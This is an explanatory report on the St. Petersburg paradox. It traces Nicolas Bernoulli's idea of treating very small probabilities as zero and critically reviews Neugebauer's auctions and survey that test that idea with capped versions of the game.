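# Neugebauer's survey and experiment on "moral impossibility" in the St. Petersburg paradox

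## The St. Petersburg game and the idea of moral impossibility

The St. Petersburg paradox concerns a coin-tossing game that is worth an infinite sum by the usual calculation, yet almost nobody would pay more than a few coins to play it. Mathematicians have argued about it since the early eighteenth century. One of the oldest answers comes from the Swiss mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli, who held that people treat very improbable prizes as impossible and that a just price should exclude them. In *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, a working paper of the Luxembourg School of Finance, the economist Tibor Neugebauer (2010) surveyed three centuries of answers and ran experiments to test Bernoulli's.

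### The game and its arithmetic

A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. He wins 1 coin if that happens on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, and the prize doubles with each further toss. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability. D'Alembert, in *Reflections on the Calculus of Probabilities*, called expected value the ordinary rule for what a player ought to stake, and knew of no analysis that had questioned it.

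The chance that the first heads comes on toss number k is 1/2^k, and the prize is then 2^(k−1). The two factors cancel, so every possible ending adds the same amount:

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 4 + 1/16 × 8 + … = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …

The sum grows without limit. Someone who went by expected value alone would pay any finite price for one game, although half of all games pay a single coin and three quarters pay no more than two. (In some versions, such as the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the prizes start at 2. Each term is then 1, and the sum is still infinite.)

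A capped game has a stated largest prize. Suppose play stops after N tosses, and a player who has seen only tails receives 2^N coins. The N possible endings with heads each add 1/2 to the expected value, for a total of N/2. The run of N tails has probability 1/2^N and pays 2^N, which adds 1. The capped game is therefore worth N/2 + 1 coins, so doubling the largest prize adds only half a coin. The game is worth 3 coins with a cap of 16, 3.5 with a cap of 32, and 6 with a cap of 1,024.

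Expected utility is the same sum with each prize replaced by its worth to the player, which may rise more slowly than the money. Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, and Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli each used this idea to arrive at a modest price for the game. Daniel published his version in the journal of the St. Petersburg academy, which gave the paradox its name. Nicolas thought that both men had missed the point, for reasons based on a concept he had learned from his uncle.

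### Moral certainty and moral impossibility

The uncle was Jakob Bernoulli, whose *Ars Conjectandi* (*The Art of Conjecturing*) appeared in 1713, eight years after his death. He called a thing morally certain if its probability is so close to full certainty that no one could notice the difference, and morally impossible if its probability is only as large as that difference. If 999/1000 is enough for moral certainty, then something with a probability of 1/1000 is morally impossible. Neugebauer notes that "moral" at the time meant based on opinion or belief rather than strict proof, so the term had little to do with ethics.

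Jakob needed the concept for practical reasons. Complete certainty is rare, so "necessity and custom", in Oscar Sheynin's translation, lead people to treat the morally certain as if it were absolutely certain. Jakob wanted the authorities to say where the boundary lies, at 99/100 or at 999/1000, so that judges would have a fixed standard. Scientists need a boundary too. Jakob had proved that the observed frequency of an event probably comes close to its true probability if there are enough observations, but no finite number of observations makes this certain. Scientists therefore have to decide how much doubt to disregard, and the less they disregard, the more observations they need. In the one example Jakob worked out, an urn with a disregarded doubt of 1/1000, he arrived at more than 25,500 observations.

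Later writers made the stronger claim that very improbable events do not happen. In 1843 the French mathematician Augustin Cournot argued that a heavy cone could in principle balance on its tip, but that this is so improbable as to be physically impossible. A century later, Émile Borel called the principle that such events do not happen the only law of chance. He put the limit at a probability of one in a million on the human scale, 10^-15 on the terrestrial scale and 10^-50 on the cosmic scale. Neugebauer distinguishes this claim from moral impossibility, because a morally impossible event can happen but is too improbable to deserve consideration in judgment or choice.

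The statistician Glenn Shafer reads Jakob differently. In *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency* (2006), he takes Jakob himself to have meant that a morally impossible event "will not happen", which would make Jakob the first author of Cournot's principle. *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* (2024) also traces the principle to Jakob. But Jakob's definitions favour Neugebauer's reading. Jakob called an event possible if it has even a very small part of certainty, and impossible only if it has none or infinitely little. By that standard, an event with a probability of 1/1000 is both possible and morally impossible, which makes sense only if "morally impossible" describes how people should treat the event.

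### Nicolas Bernoulli's letters

Nicolas first posed the problem in a letter of 9 September 1713 to the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort. Richard Pulskamp has translated the exchange that followed as *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). In the original game, the player threw a die until a six came up. If the prize rises with each throw as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the expected value is 6. Nicolas promised Montmort that he would find "something most curious" if the prizes were instead 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

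Montmort saw the problem as only an exercise in summing series and did not work it out, so Nicolas explained the solution in February 1714. If x is the value of the doubling game, the player has a one in six chance of winning 1 coin on the first throw and a five in six chance of facing the same game again with every prize doubled, which is worth 2x. This means x = (1 + 10x)/6, which gives x = −1/4. The absurd negative value is a sign that the true sum is infinite. But Nicolas observed that a player who paid an infinite sum would be sure to lose, since it is morally impossible that he should never throw a six.

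That last event has a probability of exactly zero, so no threshold is needed to dismiss it. In the next paragraph, Nicolas went much further. He concluded that the just value of an expectation is not always the average that the fundamental rule prescribes, because cases of very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however great their prizes. He wondered whether 6 was too high for the tamer game, and he thought a ticket in a large lottery with one or two great prizes was worth less than its share of the money. Montmort could not believe in an infinite value but was unwilling to give up the rule. He promised to write on the problem, pleaded laziness, and died in 1719 without doing so.

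The discussion resumed in 1728, when Cramer wrote to Nicolas from London. Cramer replaced the die with a coin and gave the paradox its lasting form, in which calculation gives an infinite price but no person of good sense would pay 20 coins. He argued that money stops becoming more useful once a person is rich enough. Nicolas replied on 3 July that this explains why nobody should pay an infinite sum, but not why people actually refuse to pay 20 coins. In his view, ordinary people ignore the possible millions and consider only the chances. They see a very small chance of winning and a very large chance of losing, and treat the first as impossible and the second as certain. Setting the price would therefore require finding the point at which a probability is small enough to count as zero. Nicolas admitted that nobody can find this point exactly, since the limits have "a certain latitude" and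 there is no good reason to treat a probability of 1/100 as zero but not one of 1/99.

He tried to calculate a price all the same, starting from Cramer's remark about the 20 coins. Suppose a sensible man refuses to pay 20 because he is sure of winning less than 20. Then he holds it morally impossible to win 32, the first prize above that sum, or anything larger. The chance of doing so is

1/64 + 1/128 + 1/256 + … = 1/32.

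So this man treats a probability of 1/32 as null and one of 31/32 as complete certainty. The prize of 16 coins has a probability of exactly 1/32, and if he ignores it along with the larger prizes, only the prizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 remain. Each contributes 1/2, so the game is worth 2. Nicolas then offered a second version, in which the man treats only probabilities smaller than 1/32 as null. The prize of 16 now counts too, and the value should be 2 1/2. The English translation of the 1728 letter prints 2 for both versions, but Nicolas gave 2 1/2 when he repeated the second version to Daniel in 1732. In a coin game the next probability below 1/32 is 1/64, which is why Neugebauer reports Nicolas's threshold as 1/64 and smaller.

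In the first version, Nicolas made a mistake in his method. He got 1/32 by adding up the chances of all the large prizes, but then applied it to a single prize. If he had used sums throughout, he would have kept the prize of 16, because the chance of winning 16 or more is 1/16.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody had measured the threshold, which was derived from the assumed price. If the price is 100 coins instead of Cramer's 20, the same steps put the first impossible prize at 128, the null probability at 1/128 and the value of the game at 3 1/2. It is also doubtful that people who refuse a price generally think larger prizes impossible. A man who values the game at 2 1/2 coins will refuse to pay 3. If his refusal meant that he thought all prizes above 3 impossible, he could not have counted the prizes of 4, 8 and 16 that went into his 2 1/2. Nicolas himself told Daniel that the reasoning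 was "not too exact".

Cramer replied in September 1728 with two points that still hold. First, he wanted a reason that would persuade a sensible man not to pay an infinite sum, even a man who takes very small expectations into account as he should. He was not trying to guess why people refuse, and he granted that most people ignore such expectations. Cramer thus accepted what this report calls probability neglect, the claim that people ignore small chances, but rejected probability discounting, the claim that they may or should ignore them. Nicolas held both and moved from one to the other without saying so. Cramer's second point was about method. He could consult himself to learn how much wealth would satisfy him, but he could never say at what point a probability becomes zero.

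In April 1732 Nicolas told Daniel that the theory of utility was most ingenious but did not solve the problem. He was asking what one player owes another "according to justice" for the advantage he receives, which he thought did not depend on the pleasure a particular player takes in money. Nicolas had trained as a lawyer, and he took the same standpoint as Jakob's judge, who needs a boundary that holds for both parties. He did allow that an exact price might come from combining the two utility theories with his own rule of treating small probabilities as zero.

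Neugebauer thinks it "more than conceivable" that Nicolas designed the game to find out where moral impossibility begins in games of chance. Nicolas's other work fits this view. He had applied his uncle Jakob's ideas to law in his thesis of 1709, and Beeley, in *Promoting and Perfecting the ars conjectandi*, mainly credits him with getting Jakob's unfinished book published in a form that did its author justice. In the foreword Nicolas invited Montmort, among others, to extend the theory to morals, politics and economics, and he sent Montmort the problem the same year. The game would have suited his purpose well, because it has no finite expected value, yet a person with common sense would pay only a small price to play it.

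But none of the surviving letters states such a purpose. The 1713 letter lists the doubling prizes alongside powers of three, squares and cubes, which looks more like a set of exercises on series. The idea of neglecting small probabilities first appears five months later, when Nicolas infers it from the failure of the ordinary rule. Neugebauer's interpretation that the game was designed for this purpose is plausible, and his experiments do not depend on it.

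### Buffon's threshold and the child with the coin

The French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon heard of the game from Cramer in Geneva in 1730 and published his own treatment in 1777. Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) translated it into English in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*. They think it very likely that Buffon knew of Nicolas's explanation, though he did not credit him. Buffon gave two main reasons for the low price: the worth of money declines, and very small probabilities count as zero. He also gave a threshold for such probabilities that does not come from the price of the game, something Nicolas had lacked.

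Buffon looked for a probability that people demonstrably disregard, and he chose the fear of death because he thought it the strongest fear. According to his mortality tables, the odds are 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 will live through the next 24 hours. Since a healthy man of that age does not fear dying within the day, Buffon concluded that any probability of 1/10,000 or less should count as zero. By this rule, a single ticket in a lottery with one prize and ten thousand blanks gives no reason for hope. If a man insisted on buying a ticket every day, Buffon would bet him at even odds that he would die before he won.

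Buffon sent the idea to Daniel Bernoulli, who approved of the principle but disputed the threshold of 1/10,000. Bernoulli wrote in 1762 that the mortality tables include people who are already ill and do fear dying. A healthy man's risk is smaller, so he argued that the threshold should be 1/100,000 instead. Buffon conceded a little but thought a tenfold change unnecessary.

Buffon also considered an objection based on how people behave. A man who receives a large deposit from a friend writes a note about it the same day, as if his sudden death were a real possibility. Buffon answered that the man does this out of honesty towards his friend, not out of fear for himself. This reply is weak because the note is useful to the friend only if the man may die before he returns the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that Buffon infers what people ought to ignore from what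 men of his age do ignore, which works only if everyday reactions to risk are always rational.

For money, Buffon relaxed the limit to 1/1,000, on the ground that hopes of gain are much weaker than the fear of death. The tenth prize of the game has a probability of 1/1,024. He stopped counting there, and ten terms of 1/2 écu gave him a price of 5 écus. (Strictly, 1/1,024 already lies below his limit, and nine terms give 4 1/2.)

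He found support for the 5 écus in an actual trial. A child tossed a coin through 2,048 complete games. Of these, 1,060 paid 1 écu, 494 paid 2, 232 paid 4, and so on up to six games that paid 256. The total came to 10,057 écus, an average of 4.91 per game.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the average prize depends on how many games one plays. In 2,048 games, one expects about 1,024 to end on the first toss, 512 on the second, and so on down to a single game on the eleventh, and each of these eleven groups adds half an écu to the average. Buffon therefore expected an average of about 5 1/2 écus for 2,048 games, 4 for 256 games and almost 10 for about a million. He noticed the trend but set it aside, since a million games would take more than 13 years at six hours a day. His result also seems low compared with a computer study cited by Neugebauer, which repeated the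 whole trial 1,000 times and found a mean of 9.8 per game and a median of 6.8. Hey and colleagues point out that Buffon's trial was an experiment in statistics, not in economic behaviour. Nobody in it chose or priced anything, so it has no bearing on whether people neglect small probabilities.

### The spread of the thresholds

D'Alembert held that nobody would want to risk a sizable sum on an outcome with a probability of 1/128 or less, even for immense winnings. One can compare the proposals by dropping every prize whose probability falls below each limit and calculating the resulting price of the game. Borel did not offer his figure as a rule for pricing the game, but including it widens the range of limits compared.

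| Threshold | Where it comes from | Largest prize counted | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/32 | Nicolas Bernoulli, from the refusal to pay 20 coins | 16 | 2.5 |
| 1/128 or less | D'Alembert, from what people would stake on an immense prize | 32 | 3 |
| About 1/1,000 | Buffon, for money | 512 | 5 |
| 1/10,000 or less | Buffon, from the fear of death | 4,096 | 6.5 |
| 1/100,000 or less | Daniel Bernoulli, correcting Buffon | 32,768 | 8 |
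| Below 1/1,000,000 | Borel, for the human scale | 262,144 | 9.5 |

Daniel Bernoulli's threshold is about 3,000 times smaller than Nicolas Bernoulli's, but the value of the game rises only from 2.5 to 8, because each halving of the threshold adds one more prize to the sum and raises the value by half a coin. Every threshold in the table is therefore consistent with the observation that started the argument, that no sensible person would pay 20. That observation doesn't establish which threshold is right, or that people apply one at all, since a utility theory also yields a low price.

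The spread counts against one fixed limit for all purposes. Buffon himself used two, a strict one for death and a looser one for money, and Neugebauer expects the limit to vary with the person and the stakes. The spread is weaker evidence against the idea that people have some limit in a given situation. Whether they do, and where it lies, is a question about behaviour, and none of these authors tested it by having people name a price. Capped games make such a test possible. Someone who disregards everything beyond a certain prize has no reason to pay more when the cap moves from one very improbable sum to a larger one, even though each doubling of the cap adds half a coin to the expected value.

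## The three experiments and their results

Doubling the cap changes the game only after the longest run of tails. With a cap of 16 euros, a run of four tails pays 16 and has a probability of 1/16. If the cap rises to 32, the player tosses once more after that run, so he has a 1/32 chance of winning 16 and a 1/32 chance of winning 32. A cap of 64 splits the 1/32 chance of winning 32 into a 1/64 chance of 32 and a 1/64 chance of 64. Each doubling therefore improves an outcome half as probable as the one improved before. If bids rise between the caps of 16 and 32 but no further, bidders seem to give no weight to prizes above 32.

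Neugebauer tested each cap on a different group of people and compared the groups. This kept participants from raising their bids just because they saw a better game next to a worse one. But groups can differ for reasons unrelated to the cap.

### Why bids should show what the game is worth

Two of the three studies used a second-price auction. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder buys the game at the second-highest bid. A person's own bid therefore affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she does. Suppose the game is worth 3 euros to her. If she bids 2 and the best rival bid is 2.50, she misses the chance to buy the game for 50 cents less than it is worth to her. If she bids 4 and the best rival bid is 3.50, she wins and pays 50 cents too much. If the best rival bid does not fall between her bid and 3 euros, she does as well as she would have by bidding 3. EconPort's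 student handbook page *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auction* therefore calls bidding one's true value a dominant strategy, meaning that no other bid does better whatever the rivals do.

People often do not bid their true value in second-price auctions. Rosato and Tymula (2024), in *A novel experimental test of truthful bidding in second-price auctions*, auctioned a travel mug and then compared each bid with the same person's choices between buying the mug and taking money. Half of the participants had bid too little, 37% too much, and only 13% truthfully. Nor does theory predict truthful bids from everyone. Karni and Safra (1989) showed that bidding one's value in these auctions is equivalent to maximising expected utility. Someone who sets small probabilities to zero does not maximise expected utility, so truthful bids are not guaranteed from exactly the people the experiment was meant to find.

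Neugebauer conceded that auction bids may be too low, but he argued that the bias may affect every cap in the same way. This is a reasonable defence of comparing bids across caps, but not of the level of the bids. The defence also assumes that people respond to the game at all. If students habitually offer a euro or two for any classroom gamble, their bids will barely change with the cap, whatever they think of small probabilities.

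### The Hanover classrooms

In January and April 2007, Neugebauer held auctions for the St. Petersburg game in three of his lectures at the Leibniz University of Hannover. The 137 economics students received no fee and staked their own money. The winner drew from a bag with two table-tennis balls, one marked with a plus sign. Each marked ball doubled the prize and went back into the bag, and the first unmarked ball ended the game. While they waited for the result, the students answered a quiz about the game, including its expected value, for prizes of 10 euros. Their answers did not correlate significantly with their bids.

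Twenty-two third-year students bid on a game capped at 250 euros, while 28 others in the same hall bid on a game with no cap. The difference appeared only on the written sheets. In two fourth-year courses, 30 students bid on a game capped at 1,000 euros and 47 on one capped at 10,000. To make the prizes credible, Neugebauer showed the students a bag containing a considerable amount of money.

The median bid was 1.50 euros for the 250 cap, 2.01 for the 1,000 cap, 2.00 for the 10,000 cap and 1.85 for the uncapped game. The expected values of the three capped games are about 5, 6 and 7.60 euros. Neugebauer compared the groups with the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one group's bids tend to rank higher than another's. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the cap had no effect, was 0.329 for the uncapped game against the 250 cap and 0.859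 for the 10,000 cap against the 1,000 cap. None of the six pairwise comparisons was significant at the 10% level.

Ten students attended both fourth-year courses and bid twice. Neugebauer left them out of the comparison, but they are the only participants known to have bid under two different caps. Five of the ten changed their bids, in no systematic direction.

The paper is inconsistent about some of these figures. The medians above come from its main table, but an overview in the appendix gives 1.85 for the 250 cap and 1.50 for the uncapped game. The p-value of 0.329 fits the main table better, because it points to slightly higher bids for the uncapped game. Another appendix table swaps the sizes of the same two groups, and the text gives 29 students in the 1,000 group while the tables give 30. These errors do not affect the conclusion, because the medians differ by only 35 cents in either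 version.

The lowest cap in this study was 250, so it could at most show that prizes above 250 add nothing to the bids. The first such prize, 256, has a probability of 1/512 in the uncapped game, so Neugebauer concluded only that people may treat probabilities of 1/500 or less as zero. He needed lower caps to find out whether the threshold probability is higher.

### Lower caps in Hanover and Granada

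The second study was a survey of 361 people, most of them students, in the student restaurant on the Hanover campus. The interviewers showed each person a tree diagram of the game and a table with every prize and its probability. They asked for the highest price the person would pay to play, then restated the smallest and largest prizes and let the person revise that price. Then they offered to sell the game for 5 euros. The stated prices were hypothetical, but the sale was real, and those who bought the game played at once by betting on odd or even rolls of a die.

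For the third study, two lecturers at the University of Granada repeated the second-price auction with third-year economics students. Francis Lagos ran it in three classes in May 2008, with caps of 16, 32 and 64 euros. Juan Antonio Lacomba ran it in two classes in April 2009, with caps of 128 and 1,024. Unlike in the Hanover auctions, the students saw every possible prize on their sheets. (The text gives a total of 232 students, but the groups add up to 233.)

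The table shows the results of both studies, with the expected value of each game for comparison. All amounts are in euros.

| Study | Cap | Expected value | People | Median bid or offer | Average bid or offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanover survey | 10 | 2.63 | 50 | 1.00 | 1.39 |
| | 16 | 3.00 | 50 | 2.00 | 2.58 |
| | 32 | 3.50 | 51 | 3.00 | 3.56 |
| | 50 | 3.78 | 50 | 3.00 | 3.17 |
| | 100 | 4.28 | 85 | 3.00 | 4.82 |
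| | 1,000 | 5.98 | 75 | 3.00 | 5.91 |
| Granada auctions | 16 | 3.00 | 40 | 1.10 | 1.44 |
| | 32 | 3.50 | 44 | 1.58 | 2.06 |
| | 64 | 4.00 | 59 | 1.50 | 2.09 |
| | 128 | 4.50 | 28 | 1.94 | 2.16 |
| | 1,024 | 6.00 | 62 | 2.00 | 2.12 |

In the survey, the median offer rose by a euro when the cap went from 10 to 16 and by another euro when it went from 16 to 32. Both increases were significant, the second with a p-value of 0.018. Above 32 the median stayed the same, although the expected value of the game rose by almost 2.50 euros. No comparison among the four highest caps had a p-value below 0.165. In the groups with caps of 32 or more, offers rose with income, by about 75 cents for each step up a scale of eight income bands.

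The Granada bids were lower, as expected when people stake real money, but the pattern was similar. The difference between the 16 and 32 caps was significant (p = 0.041), and no comparison among the higher caps had a p-value below 0.43. However, the medians were less flat than in the survey, rising by 48 cents from the 16 cap to the 32 cap and by another 42 cents from there to the 1,024 cap.

### A threshold of 1/32

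Neugebauer concluded that people value the game as if probabilities below 1/32 were zero, as Nicolas Bernoulli had conjectured. People paid more when the cap rose from 16 to 32, so they must have given some weight to a 1/32 chance of winning 32 euros. They did not pay significantly more when the cap rose to 50, which replaced that chance with a 1/64 chance of 32 and a 1/64 chance of 50.

Neugebauer describes the threshold differently in different parts of the paper. He puts it at 1/64 or less in the introduction, 1/500 or less in the classroom study, and less than 1/32 in the survey. He also writes that bids were the same for all games with probabilities smaller than 1/16. Most of these statements are compatible. "1/64 or less" and "less than 1/32" cover the same prizes, as with Nicolas's own threshold. The figure of 1/500 reflects the high caps in the classrooms, and 1/16 separates the games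 with equal bids from the shorter games, where bids differed. But he also writes in the introduction that bids were equal in games with more than six tails in a row, which would put the first of these games at a cap of 128 instead of 32.

The rule has a more serious problem when applied literally. With a cap of 32, no prize has a probability below 1/32, so the game keeps its full value of 3.50 euros. With a cap of 64, the prizes of 32 and 64 each have a probability of 1/64. If a person treats both probabilities as zero, only the prizes from 1 to 16 count, and the game is worth 2.50 euros to him. Under the rule, he should therefore pay one euro less for the longer game, even though it never pays less than the shorter one and sometimes pays more. Neither study found a significant drop of this kind.

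Neugebauer addressed this difficulty in a footnote. People are unlikely to value a better game less, he wrote, so they may act as if the small chances were pooled into a single 1/32 chance of winning 32 euros. This fits the flat medians, but it changes the hypothesis. A person who reasons this way counts the full probability of the improbable endings instead of treating them as impossible, and ignores only the prize money above 32 euros.

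### The power analysis

The claim that people ignore the larger prizes depends on bids not differing between the higher caps, so it matters whether the studies could have detected a difference. The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Neugebauer assumed a small effect, d = 0.2, meaning that the average bids for two caps differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, or about 33 cents in Granada. He used a 10% significance level, at which a test has a one in ten chance of indicating an effect when none exists. Under these assumptions, the power of the single comparisons was low, between 0.27 and 0.48.

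He therefore combined them. From the classroom study he took the three comparisons that involve the 10,000 group, which have powers of 0.320, 0.326 and 0.298. The probability that all three would miss a small effect is then

0.680 × 0.674 × 0.702 = 0.322,

which gives a combined power of 0.678. The same method gives 0.829 for the survey and 0.752 for Granada. (The text speaks of four tests in Granada, but the calculation uses three.) Multiplying the three studies' chances of a complete miss gives 0.014, and hence an overall power of 0.986. Neugebauer inferred that even a small effect is unlikely.

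Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the tests are independent, but the tests within each study share a group. All three Granada comparisons involve the 62 students with the 1,024 cap. If those students happened to bid low, all three tests would tend to miss the effect together. The true probability that all the tests miss the effect is therefore higher than the product, and the combined power is below 0.752.

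Even if the figure of 0.986 were correct, it would be only the probability that at least one of nine tests detects an effect. If the cap made no difference, nine independent tests at the 10% level would still produce at least one false positive 61% of the time. The absence of any significant result does favour no effect over a small effect in every comparison, since its probability is 39% if there is no effect and about 1% if there is a small effect in all nine. But people who counted every prize would not show the same effect in every comparison, because the expected value rises by only 28 cents between the caps of 32 and 50, and by almost 2.50 euros between 32 and 1,000. The most informative comparison in each study is therefore between the cap of 32 and the highest cap. Its power was 0.417 in the survey and 0.384 in Granada, so either test was more likely to miss a small effect than to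 detect it.

A non-significant difference also does not show that two groups are equal. According to Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, in *Beyond “non-significant” results*, it can mean either that no meaningful difference exists or that the data are too few or too variable to reveal one. An equivalence test can distinguish these cases. The researcher decides which differences are too small to matter, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, applied such tests to the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect in leading economics journals. Between 36% and 63% of the estimates failed the tests, depending on the method. One of his two limits for a negligible effect was 0.2 standard deviations, the same limit that Neugebauer used.

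Neugebauer ran no equivalence test, but his published figures allow a rough one. In Granada the average bid was 6 cents higher with the 1,024 cap than with the 32 cap. The 90% confidence interval for this difference runs from about 50 cents lower to 60 cents higher, well beyond the limit of 33 cents in either direction. A rise of 60 cents is therefore compatible with the data, and this is about as large as the rise between the 16 and 32 caps that Neugebauer counted as real.

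### Averages, sales and the omitted sessions

The survey averages rise from 3.56 euros with the 32 cap to 5.91 with the 1,000 cap, while the medians level off. Both averages are close to the expected value of the game. The difference between them is about 0.34 standard deviations, which is larger than the small effect in the power analysis and would be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary test of the two averages. It was not significant in the Mann-Whitney test because that test uses only the order of the offers, so very large offers get no extra weight.

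The very large offers are hard to trust, because everyone who named a price of 50 or 100 euros refused to buy the game for 5. They also distort the averages. Without a single offer of 100, the average for the 100 cap would fall from 4.82 to 3.69. With real money at stake in Granada, the averages for the four highest caps all lay between 2.06 and 2.16. Still, one extreme offer cannot explain the result for the 1,000 cap, where the average would be 5.31 even if an offer of 50 were excluded. Some people apparently did name higher prices for the longer game, which the median does not capture, so the flat medians show at most that the typical person ignored the larger prizes.

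The sale also casts doubt on offers that were not extreme. Of the 99 people who said they would pay 5 euros or more, only 19 bought the game at that price, and four who had named a lower price also bought it. Neugebauer reports that leaving out those who contradicted themselves does not change his conclusions. But the sale does not test the threshold, because 5 euros is more than the expected value of every game in the survey except the one with the 1,000 cap, and he does not break the purchases down by cap.

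Neugebauer also left an earlier session out of his analysis. In 2006, 115 first-year students in Hanover bid on games with caps of 10, 100 and 1,000 euros or with no cap, and the median bids were 0.10, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.50 euros. The game always pays at least 1 euro, so anyone who bids less risks missing a certain profit. No theory of small probabilities or of the worth of money explains such bids. Neugebauer said he omitted the data because the medians were low, but he lists the data in the appendix. Some later participants made the same mistake, with at least one bid of 50 cents or less in every Granada group.

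Bids differed widely between two small classes in Rome. In early 2007, eleven first-year master's students bid a median of 1 euro for the uncapped game. Nine MBA students bid a median of 6 euros for a game capped at 100 euros, whose expected value was only 4.28 euros. This gap is far larger than any difference between caps in the main studies. In Granada, and for the two highest caps in Hanover, each cap went to a separate class, so differences between classes could hide an effect of the cap or be mistaken for one.

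The survey largely avoids this problem because its participants all came from the same restaurant, but their offers were hypothetical. The Granada students staked real money, but in separate classes. Both studies found a rise from 16 to 32 and little or no rise in the typical bid after that. Because the studies have different weaknesses, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

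## Other explanations of the low and equal bids

In Neugebauer's results, people bid little, and above a cap of 32 euros the typical bid hardly rises with the cap. Almost every proposed answer to the paradox yields a low price, so the low bids do little to show which answer is right. The effect of the cap is more useful, because the theories disagree about what should happen to bids when it goes up.

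### Diminishing utility

Daniel Bernoulli assumed that the value of an extra coin is inversely proportional to a person's wealth, so utility grows with the logarithm of wealth. The uncapped game is then worth about 3 ducats to someone who owns 10, 4 to someone who owns 100 and 6 to someone who owns 1,000. Cramer proposed two utility functions that ignore the player's wealth. In the first, utility grows with the square root of the prize, and the game is worth 2.9 coins. In the second, utility is proportional to the prize up to 2^24 coins (about 16.8 million) and constant above that, and the game is worth 13 coins.

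In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that slowly rising utility does not remove the paradox from every version of the game. If the prizes are e^2, e^4, e^8, e^16 and so on, or roughly 7, 55, 2,981 and 8.9 million coins, their logarithms double with each toss, just as the prizes do in the original game. The expected logarithmic utility is therefore infinite. Such a game exists for any utility function without an upper limit, so only bounded utility rules out the paradox in all versions.

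For the capped games, a utility-based explanation of the bids depends on how quickly utility flattens between 32 and 1,024 euros, which in turn depends on whether the bidder takes the rest of her money into account. Neugebauer did not do the short calculation that shows what logarithmic utility implies for his games.

Suppose she considers only the prize. With logarithms to base 2, prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 euros have utilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The game with a cap of 16 then has an expected utility of

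1/2 × 0 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 2 + 1/16 × 3 + 1/16 × 4 = 15/16.

The sum of money with this utility is 2^(15/16), or 1.92 euros. In general, a game capped at 2^N euros is worth 2^(1 − 2^−N) euros to her. This gives 1.96 euros for a cap of 32 and just under 2.00 for a cap of 1,024, so the value barely changes even though she ignores none of the possible outcomes.

Now suppose she owns 1,000 euros and applies the logarithm to her whole wealth, as Daniel Bernoulli intended. She will pay at most the price p at which the average logarithm of (1,000 − p + prize) equals the logarithm of 1,000. This price is about 3.5 euros for a cap of 32 and 5.5 for a cap of 1,024, not far below the expected values of 3.50 and 6. A prize of 32 euros is 32 times the smallest prize but adds only 3% to her wealth, so her utility is close to a straight line for most of the prizes.

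The flat bids count against this second theory, which predicts a rise of 2 euros. The Granada averages are compatible with a rise of about 60 cents at most. The survey averages do match the theory, but they come from hypothetical offers. The first theory predicts a rise of 4 cents, which is too small to detect in an experiment of this size, so the flat bids fit it about as well as they fit neglect.

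The step from a cap of 16 to a cap of 32 is more informative. Logarithmic utility of the prize again predicts a rise of about 4 cents, but the median bid rose by 48 cents in Granada and by a euro in the survey.

### Limited funds

No banker can pay a prize larger than his fortune, so a real game always has a cap, even if no one states it. The French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson concluded that a banker with 2^N coins should charge only about N/2. The price is small even when the fortune is large. Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt (2008) calculate in *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries* that the game is worth 26 dollars if the prizes start at 2 dollars and the banker can pay up to 33.6 million dollars.

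The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several replies, including that a central bank could write a cheque for any finite sum, and that anyone who gives the promise even a slight chance of being honest still faces an infinite expected value. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that such cheques would cause inflation, making the largest prizes nearly worthless. This dispute does not affect a capped game that the organiser can afford. In that game, a player who goes by expected value should bid half a euro more each time the cap doubles, until the cap exceeds the sum she believes the organiser has.

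Neugebauer considers bounded utility and limited funds the best-known alternatives to the neglect of small probabilities. He rejects both because each would need an implausibly low limit to explain why bids are equal once the cap exceeds 32 euros. Either utility would have to stop rising at 32 euros, so that a student would be as pleased with 32 euros as with unlimited wealth, or students would have to believe that the organiser could not pay more than 32 euros.

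A limit of 32 euros on utility or on the organiser's funds is far-fetched, which counts against both explanations, but the bids do not. Either limit makes the game worth 3 euros at a cap of 16 and 3.50 at every higher cap. Neugebauer's own idea of pooling the small chances into one chance of winning 32 euros gives the same prices. The argument also does not affect logarithmic utility of the prize, which flattens the bids without any limit at 32 euros.

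### Repetition, risk and losses

The French mathematician Condorcet argued in 1781 that expected value is a meaningful price only for someone who plays many times. A game capped at 2 coins pays either 1 or 2, never its expected value of 1.50, and only the average over many games approaches that figure. The uncapped game has no finite average. In 1945 William Feller showed that it still has a fair price per game if the price depends on the number of games played. That price is half the base-2 logarithm of the number of games. Buffon had expected the average prize in his coin trials to grow in the same way. For a single game the formula gives zero, which is less than the smallest prize. The law of large numbers is therefore not a reason to pay the expected value for a single game, but it also doesn't determine another price or whether bids should depend on the cap.

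John Maynard Keynes thought that a gamble loses value as its risk grows. As the cap increases from 32 to 1,024, the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, rises from about 6 to 39 euros, much faster than the expected value. If people subtract a small fixed share of the standard deviation from the expected value, their price first rises with the cap and then falls, and it may look flat in between. Thomas Epps pointed out in 1978 that a person following this rule would refuse to play the uncapped game even for free, because its standard deviation is infinite.

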